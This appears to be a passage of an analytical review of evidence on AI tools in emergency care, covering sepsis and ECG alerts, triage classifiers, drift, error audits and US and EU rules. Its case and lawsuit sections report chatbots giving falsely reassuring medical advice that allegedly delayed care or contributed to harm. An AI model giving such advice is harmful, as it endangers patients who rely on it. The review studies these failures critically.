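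Women made up 48.3% of patients on AI days and 63.1% on the other days, although alternating days should produce similar groups. Chance would almost never produce a gap this large in a sample this size, so something besides the AI must have differed. The researchers adjusted for sex and other differences, but the study is still only weak evidence that the AI saved time. The AI wrongly flagged 14 of 58 ECGs without a heart attack, compared with 9 for physicians, and the researchers could not measure how many unnecessary consultations or procedures followed. Hospital mortality was about 17% in both groups.

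*Artificial Intelligence for Cardiac Ischemia Detection*, a review, describes a retrospective analysis of 1,032 American patients in which an AI ECG model would have cut unnecessary activations of the treatment team from 41.8% to 7.9%. But doctors had already activated the team for all of these patients, so the analysis could not count the new false alarms the model would have raised in other patients.

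The time an alert can save also depends on how fast the hospital already is. *An Artificial Intelligence-Based Alarm Strategy Facilitates Management of Acute Myocardial Infarction*, a before-and-after study of 89 heart attack patients, found that an alarm cut the median time from ECG to activating the team from six minutes to four.

### Sepsis alerts and deaths

The strongest claim of lives saved is for COMPOSER, a sepsis model at the University of California San Diego. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) compared septic patients at two emergency departments before and after the model began sending alerts to nurses, with 6,217 patients included between January 2021 and April 2023. In-hospital deaths from sepsis fell by 17% in relative terms, according to the later paper *Development and prospective implementation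 of a large language model based system*.

The study can't establish that the alerts caused the whole fall. The hospitals introduced them as part of a wider effort to improve care, and waves of COVID-19 changed the patients and the workload during those years. Unlike the Houston trial, the study didn't compare hospitals using the model with a randomly chosen group still waiting for it.

An alert can also change who counts as septic, as with Epic's revised model. Suppose a hospital records 1,000 septic patients and 120 of them die, a death rate of 12%. Alerts then prompt doctors to test and treat 200 milder cases that they would not have recorded as sepsis before, and four of these patients die. Even if the alerts saved nobody, the death rate falls to 10.3% (124 of 1,200), a relative drop of 14%. It is unclear whether this happened in San Diego.

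The possible harms include unnecessary antibiotics for patients who never had sepsis. Detecting this harm would require a comparison that covers everyone who triggered an alert, not just patients with sepsis.

### Triage support for nurses

Andrew Taylor and colleagues evaluated a triage tool in three emergency departments of one American health system. *AI-Based Triage Decision Support* (Levin, Steinhart and colleagues, 2026) then used the data to study the tool's financial effects. The tool estimates the risks of death or intensive care, emergency surgery, and admission from the patient's age, sex, vital signs, main complaint, known illnesses and mode of arrival. It recommends level 1 or 2 when either of the first two risks is high, and uses the risk of admission to choose among levels 3 to 5. Nurses see the recommendation within seconds, with an explanation that puts SHAP values into sentences,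 and can overrule it.

The departments introduced the tool at different times between May 2021 and April 2023. The researchers compared the 180 days before and after at each one.

| Level assigned | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 22,769 (27.3%) | 22,721 (24.9%) |
| 3 | 40,701 (48.8%) | 36,223 (39.7%) |
| 4 or 5 | 19,934 (23.9%) | 32,300 (35.4%) |
| All visits | 83,404 | 91,244 |

The median stay fell from 311 to 292 minutes, and the researchers attribute about 16 of those 19 minutes to the tool after adjusting for other differences. Patients at levels 4 and 5 often go to a fast-track area, so moving people from level 3 to those levels could shorten the level 3 queue. It might also correct some of the over-triage that Sax and colleagues found in California.

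A change in the mix of patients could also explain these numbers. The number of patients at levels 1 and 2 barely changed, while total visits rose by more than 9%. If the additional patients were mostly mild cases, perhaps because people were returning to hospitals after the pandemic, the median stay would have fallen even without the tool. Levin and colleagues instead attribute the extra visits to capacity that the tool freed. The staggered start makes it less likely that one outside event explains all the results, but each department's result is still a before-and-after comparison. Levin also works for Danaher, a diagnostics company.

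The main safety question is how many of the patients now at level 4 or 5 turned out to need critical care, and changes in length of stay and revenue don't measure this. The study also can't show whether the explanations helped, because every recommendation came with one.

Nurses may be reluctant to accept a triage tool's advice. TechTarget reports that UMass Memorial Health piloted a tool called KATE in two emergency departments and is extending it to all of them, but had to overcome nurses' scepticism of AI.

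A randomised study from Istanbul reports a far larger benefit, but its numbers are hard to believe. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence-supported Triage Systems on Emergency Department Management* (Boğa, 2026) describes 18,000 adults assigned equally to triage with an AI system, the Emergency Severity Index or the Manchester Triage System. The odds of dying in the emergency department were 0.39 times as high with AI as with the Manchester system (interval 0.32 to 0.47). With 6,000 patients per group, an interval that narrow implies roughly 150 deaths with AI and 370 with the Manchester system. About 6% of the Manchester group would then have died before leaving the department, nearly twice the share of Californian patients who needed any critical intervention. Even though the study was randomised, its result needs independent checking before anyone relies on it.

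### Language models and symptom checkers

There is less prospective evidence on LLMs. The San Diego team has added an LLM to COMPOSER, and *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* describes how it works. When COMPOSER's score falls in a range where it predicts sepsis poorly, the LLM assesses 19 possible diagnoses, including sepsis and conditions that resemble it, such as heart failure and a clot in the lungs. This limits the LLM to borderline cases, where a second check is most useful. Any benefit therefore comes from the combined system and is little evidence of how an LLM would perform alone at a triage desk.

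Wong and Wong call for prospective triage studies at several hospitals before anyone uses systems like theirs. They envisage the LLM working in the background as a second reader and referring disputed or high-risk cases to a senior nurse. A trial of that arrangement would have to measure both the LLM's accuracy and the senior nurse's response time.

Cotte and colleagues studied patients at home, examining how their plans to seek care and their actual use of it changed after an AI symptom check. Xi (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI)-supported symptom self-assessment led to more appropriate patient care-seeking decisions*, reports that users were less uncertain and used health services more appropriately. A change after the check may have another cause, because symptoms develop and people reconsider. Fewer emergency visits would be an improvement only if the people who stayed at home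 were safe, so researchers need to follow them up.

### Running a model silently

In silent running, a hospital connects a model to live data and records its output without showing it to staff. The Copenhagen researchers did this for half of the alerts, and the Busan team did it on the days when doctors worked without AI. The Houston hospitals sent scans to the software before their alerts went live, which gave them time to fix technical problems.

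Downtime can matter as much as accuracy. Copenhagen's classifier processed only 74.7% of calls because of downtime. It detected 85.0% of cardiac arrests in the calls it processed, so it could have flagged only about 64% of all arrests, fewer than dispatchers recognised on their own. Sepsis Watch, a system at Duke University Hospital, was running 99.34% of the time during a six-month pilot, according to *Exploring the Potentials of Artificial Intelligence in Sepsis Management*.

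Silent running also shows whether a model's accuracy holds up on new patients. In Copenhagen it did, with a sensitivity of 85.0%, compared with 84.1% in an earlier test on stored calls. Because staff don't see the alerts, the alerts can't affect the diagnoses used to judge the model. This was also true in the silent test of Epic's revised sepsis model in Massachusetts.

The run has to be long enough to include enough real cases. To measure a sensitivity of about 85% to within 5 percentage points, researchers need around 200 confirmed cases. Cardiac arrests made up 0.66% of Copenhagen's calls, so collecting 200 would take about 30,000 calls, or nearly three months at the rate the classifier processed them. A single hospital could need years to collect 200 heart attacks of the type ARISE studied.

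Hiding the AI's output can delay help for patients. In the Copenhagen trial, dispatchers missed 32 cardiac arrests for which the software had generated an alert they were not shown. Some of those patients might have received help sooner if the dispatcher had seen the alert, though the results for visible alerts suggest that many would not have. The Busan team reduced this risk by showing doctors the AI's reading after they had recorded their own.

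Silent runs and other studies that only compare predictions can't show how staff will respond. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI can boost triage efficiency in emergency departments, Mount Sinai finds* describes a two-month study at seven hospitals that compared a model with more than 500 nurses. According to epocrates, the model identified 70.8% of the patients who were later admitted, and the nurses identified 64.8%. Those figures don't show whether using the model would get any patient a bed sooner.

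### Drift after launch

A model that does well in a silent run can get worse later, as patients, equipment and record-keeping change. Gradual drift is harder to notice than the surge in sepsis alerts at the start of the pandemic. The easiest check is to count alerts. If a department normally has 84 a week, random variation will usually keep the count between about 66 and 102, so 120 in a week deserves investigation. So does a sudden fall, which may mean laboratory results have stopped reaching the model.

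To check whether the model still finds the right patients, a hospital has to compare alerts with confirmed diagnoses, because alert counts alone don't show this. The comparison takes time when the condition is rare. If sensitivity drops from 85% to 75%, the hospital needs about 50 confirmed cases before the drop can be distinguished from chance. Copenhagen's classifier processed calls for 69 cardiac arrests a month, so the service could detect such a drop within about three weeks. A hospital with five relevant heart attacks a month would need ten months.

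Successful alerts make the model harder to monitor, because patients who stay well thanks to prompt treatment look like false alarms in the records. The model's positive predictive value can therefore appear to fall after launch. If the hospital retrains the model on these records, it may learn that such patients are at low risk, just as the pneumonia models learned that asthma was protective.

This problem doesn't affect Copenhagen's results because an alert can't change whether the patient's heart had already stopped. For conditions that treatment can prevent, a hospital could keep hiding a small random share of alerts after launch and use those patients for comparison, but this is hard to justify once staff believe the alerts save lives. The hospital could instead track the steps between alert and outcome, such as how often nurses examine the patient and what they find.

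A model can also detect some unfamiliar cases itself. *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know”* (Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues, 2021) describes COMPOSER, a model that labels a case "indeterminate" if the data look erroneous, have too many gaps or differ too much from its training data. A rising share of indeterminate cases can therefore be a sign of drift before anyone has confirmed a diagnosis. These patients still need attention, so the display should make clear that they have no alert because they have no score, not because their risk is low.

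## Incident reports and case-by-case error analysis

Live studies compare groups of patients, so they rarely show how one patient's care went wrong. A good incident report follows a single patient from the first question to treatment and shows how long each step took, but it can't show how often the same failure happens to other patients.

### A missed warning in Switzerland

*Delayed diagnosis of a transient ischemic attack caused by ChatGPT* (Saenger, Hunger and colleagues, 2024) describes a 63-year-old man who had repeated spells of double vision. Four days before he arrived at the hospital, doctors had treated his atrial fibrillation with catheter ablation, which scars small areas of heart tissue. Atrial fibrillation can cause clots that travel to the brain, and the man was already wondering about a stroke.

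The doctor who had performed the procedure considered the symptoms harmless and told the patient to see a general practitioner or go to the emergency department if they came back. When they did, the patient instead asked ChatGPT (version 3.5), hoping for a milder explanation that would save him the trip. He typed, "Is it possible to have visual disturbance after catheter ablation?" ChatGPT answered that it was, listed causes such as medication and changes in blood pressure, said that most such disturbances soon pass, and told him to inform his doctor. The patient stayed at home and called an ambulance about 24 hours later, when a third episode began.

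By then his left hand was numb and clumsy. Scans showed no permanent damage, and the symptoms disappeared within an hour of his admission to the stroke unit. The doctors diagnosed a transient ischaemic attack (TIA), a brief interruption of the blood supply to part of the brain, and he went home after two days. The delay could have had much worse consequences. Dolmans, Hoes and colleagues (2018) note in *Patient delay in TIA* that the risk of a full stroke is high in the first 48 hours after a TIA and that urgent treatment greatly reduces it.

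The report is unusually good evidence because it includes an excerpt from the chat log, but its title puts too much blame on ChatGPT. A doctor had told the patient to seek help if the symptoms returned, and the chatbot's answer also pointed him to a doctor. He later called the doctors' explanation "partly incomprehensible" and ChatGPT's answer a "valuable, precise and understandable risk assessment". The reassurance probably contributed to the delay, but he was looking for a reason to stay at home and might have found another.

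Saenger and colleagues also asked ChatGPT, "I have visual disturbances after catheter ablation. Could this be a stroke?" This time it mentioned stroke and urged the user not to delay. The new wording changes two things at once, because it reports a current symptom and names the disease. A patient who asks this has already recognized that the symptoms might mean a stroke, which is the hardest part. A more informative test would have left out the word "stroke" and added the facts the patient had omitted, such as the double vision and its return.

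Doctors also give false reassurance. In *Service factors causing delay in specialist assessment for TIA and minor stroke*, a patient recalls that her general practitioner blamed her shingles when she asked why her arm and leg were "stopping".

### A correct answer in a Calgary waiting room

A 2026 case from Calgary also involved a long wait, but AI advice did not cause the delay. In *When AI Reassures the Dying*, the blogger rawveg retells a patient's account that CBC News published in January. Ashleigh Ronald spent seven hours in a full emergency department with nausea and worsening pain. She described her symptoms to ChatGPT, which suggested diabetic ketoacidosis and said she needed intravenous fluids and insulin. She used the answer to press the nurses for treatment and got a drip. Tests then confirmed moderate to severe ketoacidosis.

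This is one patient's account, retold second-hand. If the test results are as described, ChatGPT was right about the diagnosis. It is less certain that ChatGPT shortened her wait, because nobody knows when the nurses would otherwise have started the drip.

In the Mount Sinai test, ChatGPT Health under-triaged some simulated patients with the same illness. The two results could differ even if the products are equally good, because a chatbot that misses half of such cases will still produce successes like Ronald's in the other half.

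### Lawsuits and success stories

Other accounts come from people with a stake in how they are interpreted. According to Quartz (2026), the former Florida pastor Scott Winters sued OpenAI in July 2026 over advice from GPT-4o. He alleges that he consulted the chatbot for months about dizziness and unstable blood pressure, and that it told him to rest in a recliner and said only eight to ten more episodes would justify seeing a professional. He later nearly died of a pulmonary embolism, a clot in the lungs.

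Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* (2026) reports a suit by the family of Samuel Nelson, a student who died of an overdose. They say he had followed ChatGPT's advice about combining drugs. Futurism's *Not a Doctor* reports that the chatbot told him to go to a dark, quiet room and never encouraged him to seek medical attention. Two months after the Bloomberg Law report, The Next Web's *OpenAI sued over ChatGPT's 'dangerous' medical advice* described another suit as reportedly the first to claim that a general-purpose chatbot gave harmful medical advice, which the Nelson suit makes doubtful. The Next Web also gives OpenAI's reply that ChatGPT is not a doctor.

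These are allegations, and the reports mention no court findings. In the Winters case, a court would need to see the whole conversation. It would also have to decide whether the months of dizziness came from the clot and whether a doctor would have found the clot at an earlier visit.

There are also many stories of rescue. Michigan Public's *'ChatGPT saved my life.'* (2026) notes that such anecdotes are becoming more common online. OpenAI published one, *How ChatGPT helped Jason Aten recognize a medical emergency* (2026), about a journalist with heart failure. The number of stories on each side is very weak evidence of which outcome is more common, because companies select successes, lawyers select failures, and a patient who dies at home after a reassuring answer may leave no account.

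### What incident databases record

Regulators collect reports more systematically. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) keeps MAUDE, a public database of medical device reports. Manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused or contributed to, along with malfunctions that could cause them if they happened again. Hospitals must also report deaths and serious injuries, while doctors and patients can report voluntarily. An entry typically lists the product, the date and the type of event, with a short description, but it doesn't prove that the device caused the harm.

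Device incident reporting works best when a device visibly breaks. A nurse notices if an infusion pump stops, but when a classifier gives a septic patient a low score, the software has run normally, and the doctor who recognises the sepsis the next morning may not know there was a score. The gap in reporting is larger for chatbots that aren't sold as medical devices, because their makers have no duty to file a device report when the advice is wrong.

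Even a set of incident reports that looks complete can't give an error rate, which requires the number of errors and the number of uses. Suppose a database contains 12 reports of missed bleeds for scan reader A and 3 for scan reader B. If hospitals used A on 400,000 scans and reported one in ten of its misses, it missed 120 bleeds, or 3 per 10,000 scans. If they used B on 30,000 scans and reported one in fifty of its misses, it missed 150, or 50 per 10,000. B would then have a quarter as many reports as A but almost 17 times the miss rate. In practice, nobody knows how many misses go unreported, and the database doesn't record how often hospitals use each product.

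Calculating the true rate of missed or delayed diagnoses requires starting from everyone with the disease. *Prevalence of delayed diagnosis of acute ischemic stroke* measured this rate for doctors at a Japanese hospital. Of 408 patients with a stroke caused by a blocked artery, 49 (12.0%) did not get a diagnosis and treatment at the first contact, and 18 missed a chance of effective treatment as a result. A hospital can use the same approach to find the cases an AI system misses.

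### Collecting the misses and finding their causes

Liu, Glocker and colleagues (2022), in *The medical algorithmic audit*, describe how to investigate a medical AI system's errors. They borrow from failure modes and effects analysis, an engineering method in which a team lists the ways a process could fail and the consequences of each. The auditors define what the system is for, map the steps around it, gather data and earlier test results, test for errors, and decide what to change. Liu and colleagues also count a correct output as an error if the system clearly reached it in a flawed way, such as detecting a collapsed lung from a chest drain, because the same flaw is likely to cause errors later.

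Suppose an emergency department has used a triage classifier for a year and wants to know why some critical patients still waited too long. The incident reports describe only five cases, so the audit team lists every patient who needed intensive care or emergency surgery or who died, including people the department had sent home. The team then checks what the classifier did for each patient.

The classifier failed to flag 48 of the 400 critical patients on the list. It flagged another 12 who still went to the waiting room, so there are 60 cases to examine. None of the five incident reports concerned an ignored alert, perhaps because reporting one means reporting a colleague.

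Two clinicians then classify each case separately and discuss any disagreements.

| Cause | How the clinicians recognise it | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Missing input | The classifier flags the patient when they add the missing value | 21 |
| Misread input | The record had the necessary facts, but the score was far too low | 12 |
| Wrong threshold | The score was high but just below the cutoff | 15 |
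| Correct output ignored | The log shows an alert, but nobody acted on it | 12 |

Some cases have more than one cause. In the Swiss case, ChatGPT lacked important facts, and the patient ignored its advice to inform his doctor. The clinicians can record both causes but should count the case once, under the cause whose correction would most likely have prevented the delay.

Misses alone can mislead because a feature they share may be just as common among the patients the classifier flagged, so the team also needs cases that it got right. In all 21 missing-input cases, nobody had recorded the patient's breathing rate. The rate was unrecorded for only 35 of the 352 critical patients whom the classifier flagged, and the other 27 missed patients had one on record. The classifier therefore missed 21 of the 56 critical patients without a recorded breathing rate (38%) and 27 of the 344 with one (8%).

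The five incident reports are still useful because they may reveal a cause that the team hadn't thought of. In *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment*, Gilmore and Rowbottom applied the engineering method to lung radiotherapy. They found that a team from several professions can produce a comprehensive list of possible failures, but recommended regularly comparing the list with local incident reports.

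### Finding groups with too many errors

The next step is to look for groups of patients whom the classifier misses unusually often. Liu and colleagues suggest starting with groups defined by standard characteristics such as age and sex, then adding groups that clinicians have reason to worry about. Reading the errors one by one can reveal groups that nobody predicted.

The University of Adelaide's *Algorithmic audit for safer medical AI systems* (2022) includes the team's own audit of a classifier that detects hip fractures. The title of a companion paper it cites indicates that the X-rays came from emergency department patients. The errors included many patients with abnormal bones or joints, for example from Paget's disease, which deforms bone. The records didn't identify this group, so the auditors had to label every hip with such an abnormality. The error rate was 50% among these patients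 and 2.5% overall. The classifier also missed an extremely obvious fracture, so a radiologist's sense of which X-rays are difficult is a poor guide to where a classifier will fail.

In the invented department, 40 of the 400 critical patients took beta-blockers. The classifier missed 10 of these patients (25%), compared with 38 of the other 360 (11%). All ten were misread-input cases, in which the classifier seems to have treated a normal pulse as evidence against critical illness.

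If beta-blockers made no difference, a group of 40 would contain ten or more misses about one time in 80. But a team that checks 20 unrelated groups has about a one-in-five chance of finding at least one excess this large by luck. Liu and colleagues therefore treat subgroup results as leads to confirm in a larger sample. The medical explanation makes this lead more plausible, although people can invent a plausible explanation for almost any group after seeing the numbers.

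### Ranking the failures and choosing fixes

A hospital can't fix everything at once, so the team gives each failure a risk priority number. To calculate it, they score how severe the consequences are, how often the failure occurs and how hard it is to notice in time, then multiply the three scores. The invented department scores each factor from 1 to 4, with 4 the worst.

| Failure | Severity | Frequency | Difficulty of noticing | Product |
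|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misread input | 4 | 2 | 4 | 32 |
| Wrong threshold | 3 | 3 | 3 | 27 |
| Missing breathing rate | 3 | 3 | 2 | 18 |
| Ignored alert | 4 | 2 | 2 | 16 |

Misread inputs rank first because nothing on the screen shows that the classifier has misread the pulse. The missing breathing rate ranks third, even though it caused the most delays, because a nurse can see the empty box on the screen.

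The order depends heavily on judgement. If another clinician thought nurses would often spot a misread pulse and scored its difficulty of detection as 2, the product would fall to 16 and the failure would drop from first to joint last. In the hip-fracture audit, the team left out this third score because staff had no easy way to detect most of the failures, so nearly all of them would have scored the same. Liu and colleagues warn that the number only ranks risks against each other and doesn't measure safety, and they advise against setting a cutoff below which a risk counts as acceptable.

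Each cause in the example needs a different fix:

- **Missing breathing rate.** The software can withhold the score and ask for the measurement. This costs a nurse less than a minute per patient.
- **Wrong threshold.** The department can lower the cutoff. If this would have caught the 15 patients but added 600 false alarms over the year, staff would check 40 extra people for each patient found, and might start to ignore more alerts.
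- **Misread input.** Only the developer can retrain the model. Until then, a senior nurse can assess patients on beta-blockers without relying on the score.
- **Ignored alert.** The software can notify a second clinician if nobody responds within a few minutes.

Liu and colleagues caution that excluding a group from the AI system may lead to a two-tier service in which some patients get worse care. They also recommend that hospitals agree in advance on a minimum level of performance below which they will switch the system off, since that decision is harder to make once staff depend on the system. Switching it off suddenly is also risky if nurses are out of practice at working without it.

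They also want hospitals to report errors that another safeguard caught in time, because the next hospital may not have that safeguard. Who should do this work remains unsettled. An audit requires both clinical and technical skills, and Liu and colleagues note that standard medical training doesn't teach the two together.

### When nobody finds a miss

Suppose the department has a senior nurse assess everyone on beta-blockers, and next year none of the 40 critical patients in that group waits too long. The true miss rate could still be well above zero. If it is p, and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing no misses in n emergencies is

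(1 − p)ⁿ

The highest plausible p is usually the value that would produce no failures in n cases only 5% of the time. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 2.996/n, so the upper limit is about 3/n.

| Emergencies with no misses | True miss rate could still be |
|---|---|
| 25 | 12% |
| 40 | 7.5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

For the 40 patients on beta-blockers, the limit is 7.5%, far below the earlier 25%, so the change has probably helped. To show that the miss rate is under 1%, the department would need 300 such patients without a miss, which would take seven and a half years at 40 a year. A single miss raises the limit to about 4.7/n, where n is the number of patients.

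The formula is slightly cautious for small samples, so the exact limit for the 25 emergencies in the urology test was 11%, not 12%.

In the rule of three, n is the number of emergencies, so 10,000 visits with 300 critical patients give an n of 300. Repeated versions of a case aren't separate emergencies, so GPT-5.2's 32 correct runs on two Mount Sinai vignettes don't justify an upper limit of 3/32. The rule also applies only if someone checked every case for misses, so an incident database with no reports about a product gives no upper limit on its miss rate.

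### US rules for time-critical software

In the United States, the main question for developers is whether their software legally counts as a medical device. A law of 2016, the 21st Century Cures Act, exempts some software that supports clinical decisions. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), issued on 29 January, gives the agency's current interpretation, which isn't legally binding. To be exempt, software must meet all four of these criteria:

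1. It doesn't analyse medical images, or signals and patterns such as an ECG tracing.
2. It works with medical information, such as symptoms or a single blood pressure reading.
3. It supports a health professional's decision without replacing the professional's judgement.
4. The professional can independently review the basis for its recommendation and doesn't have to rely mainly on the software.

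Software that reads ECGs or scans fails the first criterion. A triage tool that uses complaints and one set of vital signs might pass it, but the fourth is a bigger obstacle. The FDA doesn't consider software for critical, time-sensitive decisions to meet it, because the professional is unlikely to have time to review the reasons for the software's recommendation. The agency adds that automation bias gets worse when people have to act urgently.

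So even a clear explanation can't exempt emergency software from regulation. That seems sensible, given how little heat maps protected the clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' experiment.

According to the guidance, for example, FDA doesn't intend to enforce device rules for software that predicts a patient's future risk of heart problems from facts such as blood pressure and smoking, but it will regulate the same software if it predicts the risk for the next 24 hours. Likewise, FDA doesn't intend to enforce the rules for a tool that recommends a care pathway for chronic low back pain, but it will regulate one for acute back pain from an injury or other emergency. A tool that advised a nurse about the woman with the torn aorta would therefore probably be subject to the device rules.

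Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026) discusses the 6 January version of the guidance, which has since been replaced. The law firm notes that FDA had moved the test for urgency from the third criterion to the fourth but had not defined "time-critical". It sees no fundamental deregulatory shift, although FDA's commissioner presented the revision as a cut in unnecessary regulation. Recommending an ESI level seems clearly time-critical. A tool that reorders a reading list of routine scans is harder to classify, though it would be a device regardless of urgency if it analysed the images.

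For software that could be exempt, the FDA recommends telling professionals how developers built and tested it, and showing when a patient's data are missing or unexpected. The second recommendation would help with the missing breathing rates in the example. A bar chart of SHAP values might not show that they were missing.

The rules are less clear for software used by patients at home. The exemption covers only software for health professionals, and under the guidance, software that gives recommendations to patients or caregivers meets the definition of a device. But FDA refers to its other policies for such products, and it doesn't enforce device requirements for some software it considers low-risk. A product's legal status also depends on its intended use, so OpenAI's disclaimer about diagnosis and treatment may influence a regulator more than it influences someone with chest pain.

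### Emergency triage in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act lists "emergency healthcare patient triage systems" as a high-risk use, along with AI that classifies emergency calls or sets priorities for sending ambulances. The list would therefore cover a classifier like Copenhagen's and software that recommends a triage level. It is less clear whether a general chatbot is covered, because that depends on the purpose the provider intends.

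The duties for these uses don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law that took effect on 27 July postponed them. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), in The National Law Review, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses on the high-risk list and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices. A triage classifier could belong to both groups, so a hospital should ask which date its supplier is working towards.

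Once the duties apply, providers will have to manage risks throughout the system's life, test its accuracy and give users enough information to interpret its output. They must also design the system so that the person overseeing it can understand its limits, remain aware of automation bias and override it. The Act thus relies on human oversight in the situation where FDA assumes there is too little time for a proper review. A nurse with patients waiting may not have time to work out whether to override a score, even if she has the authority to do so.

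The Act also requires high-risk systems to keep automatic logs. These may do more for safety than the explanations, because without a record of each score and alert, an audit team can't determine whether the classifier missed a patient or nobody responded to its alert.
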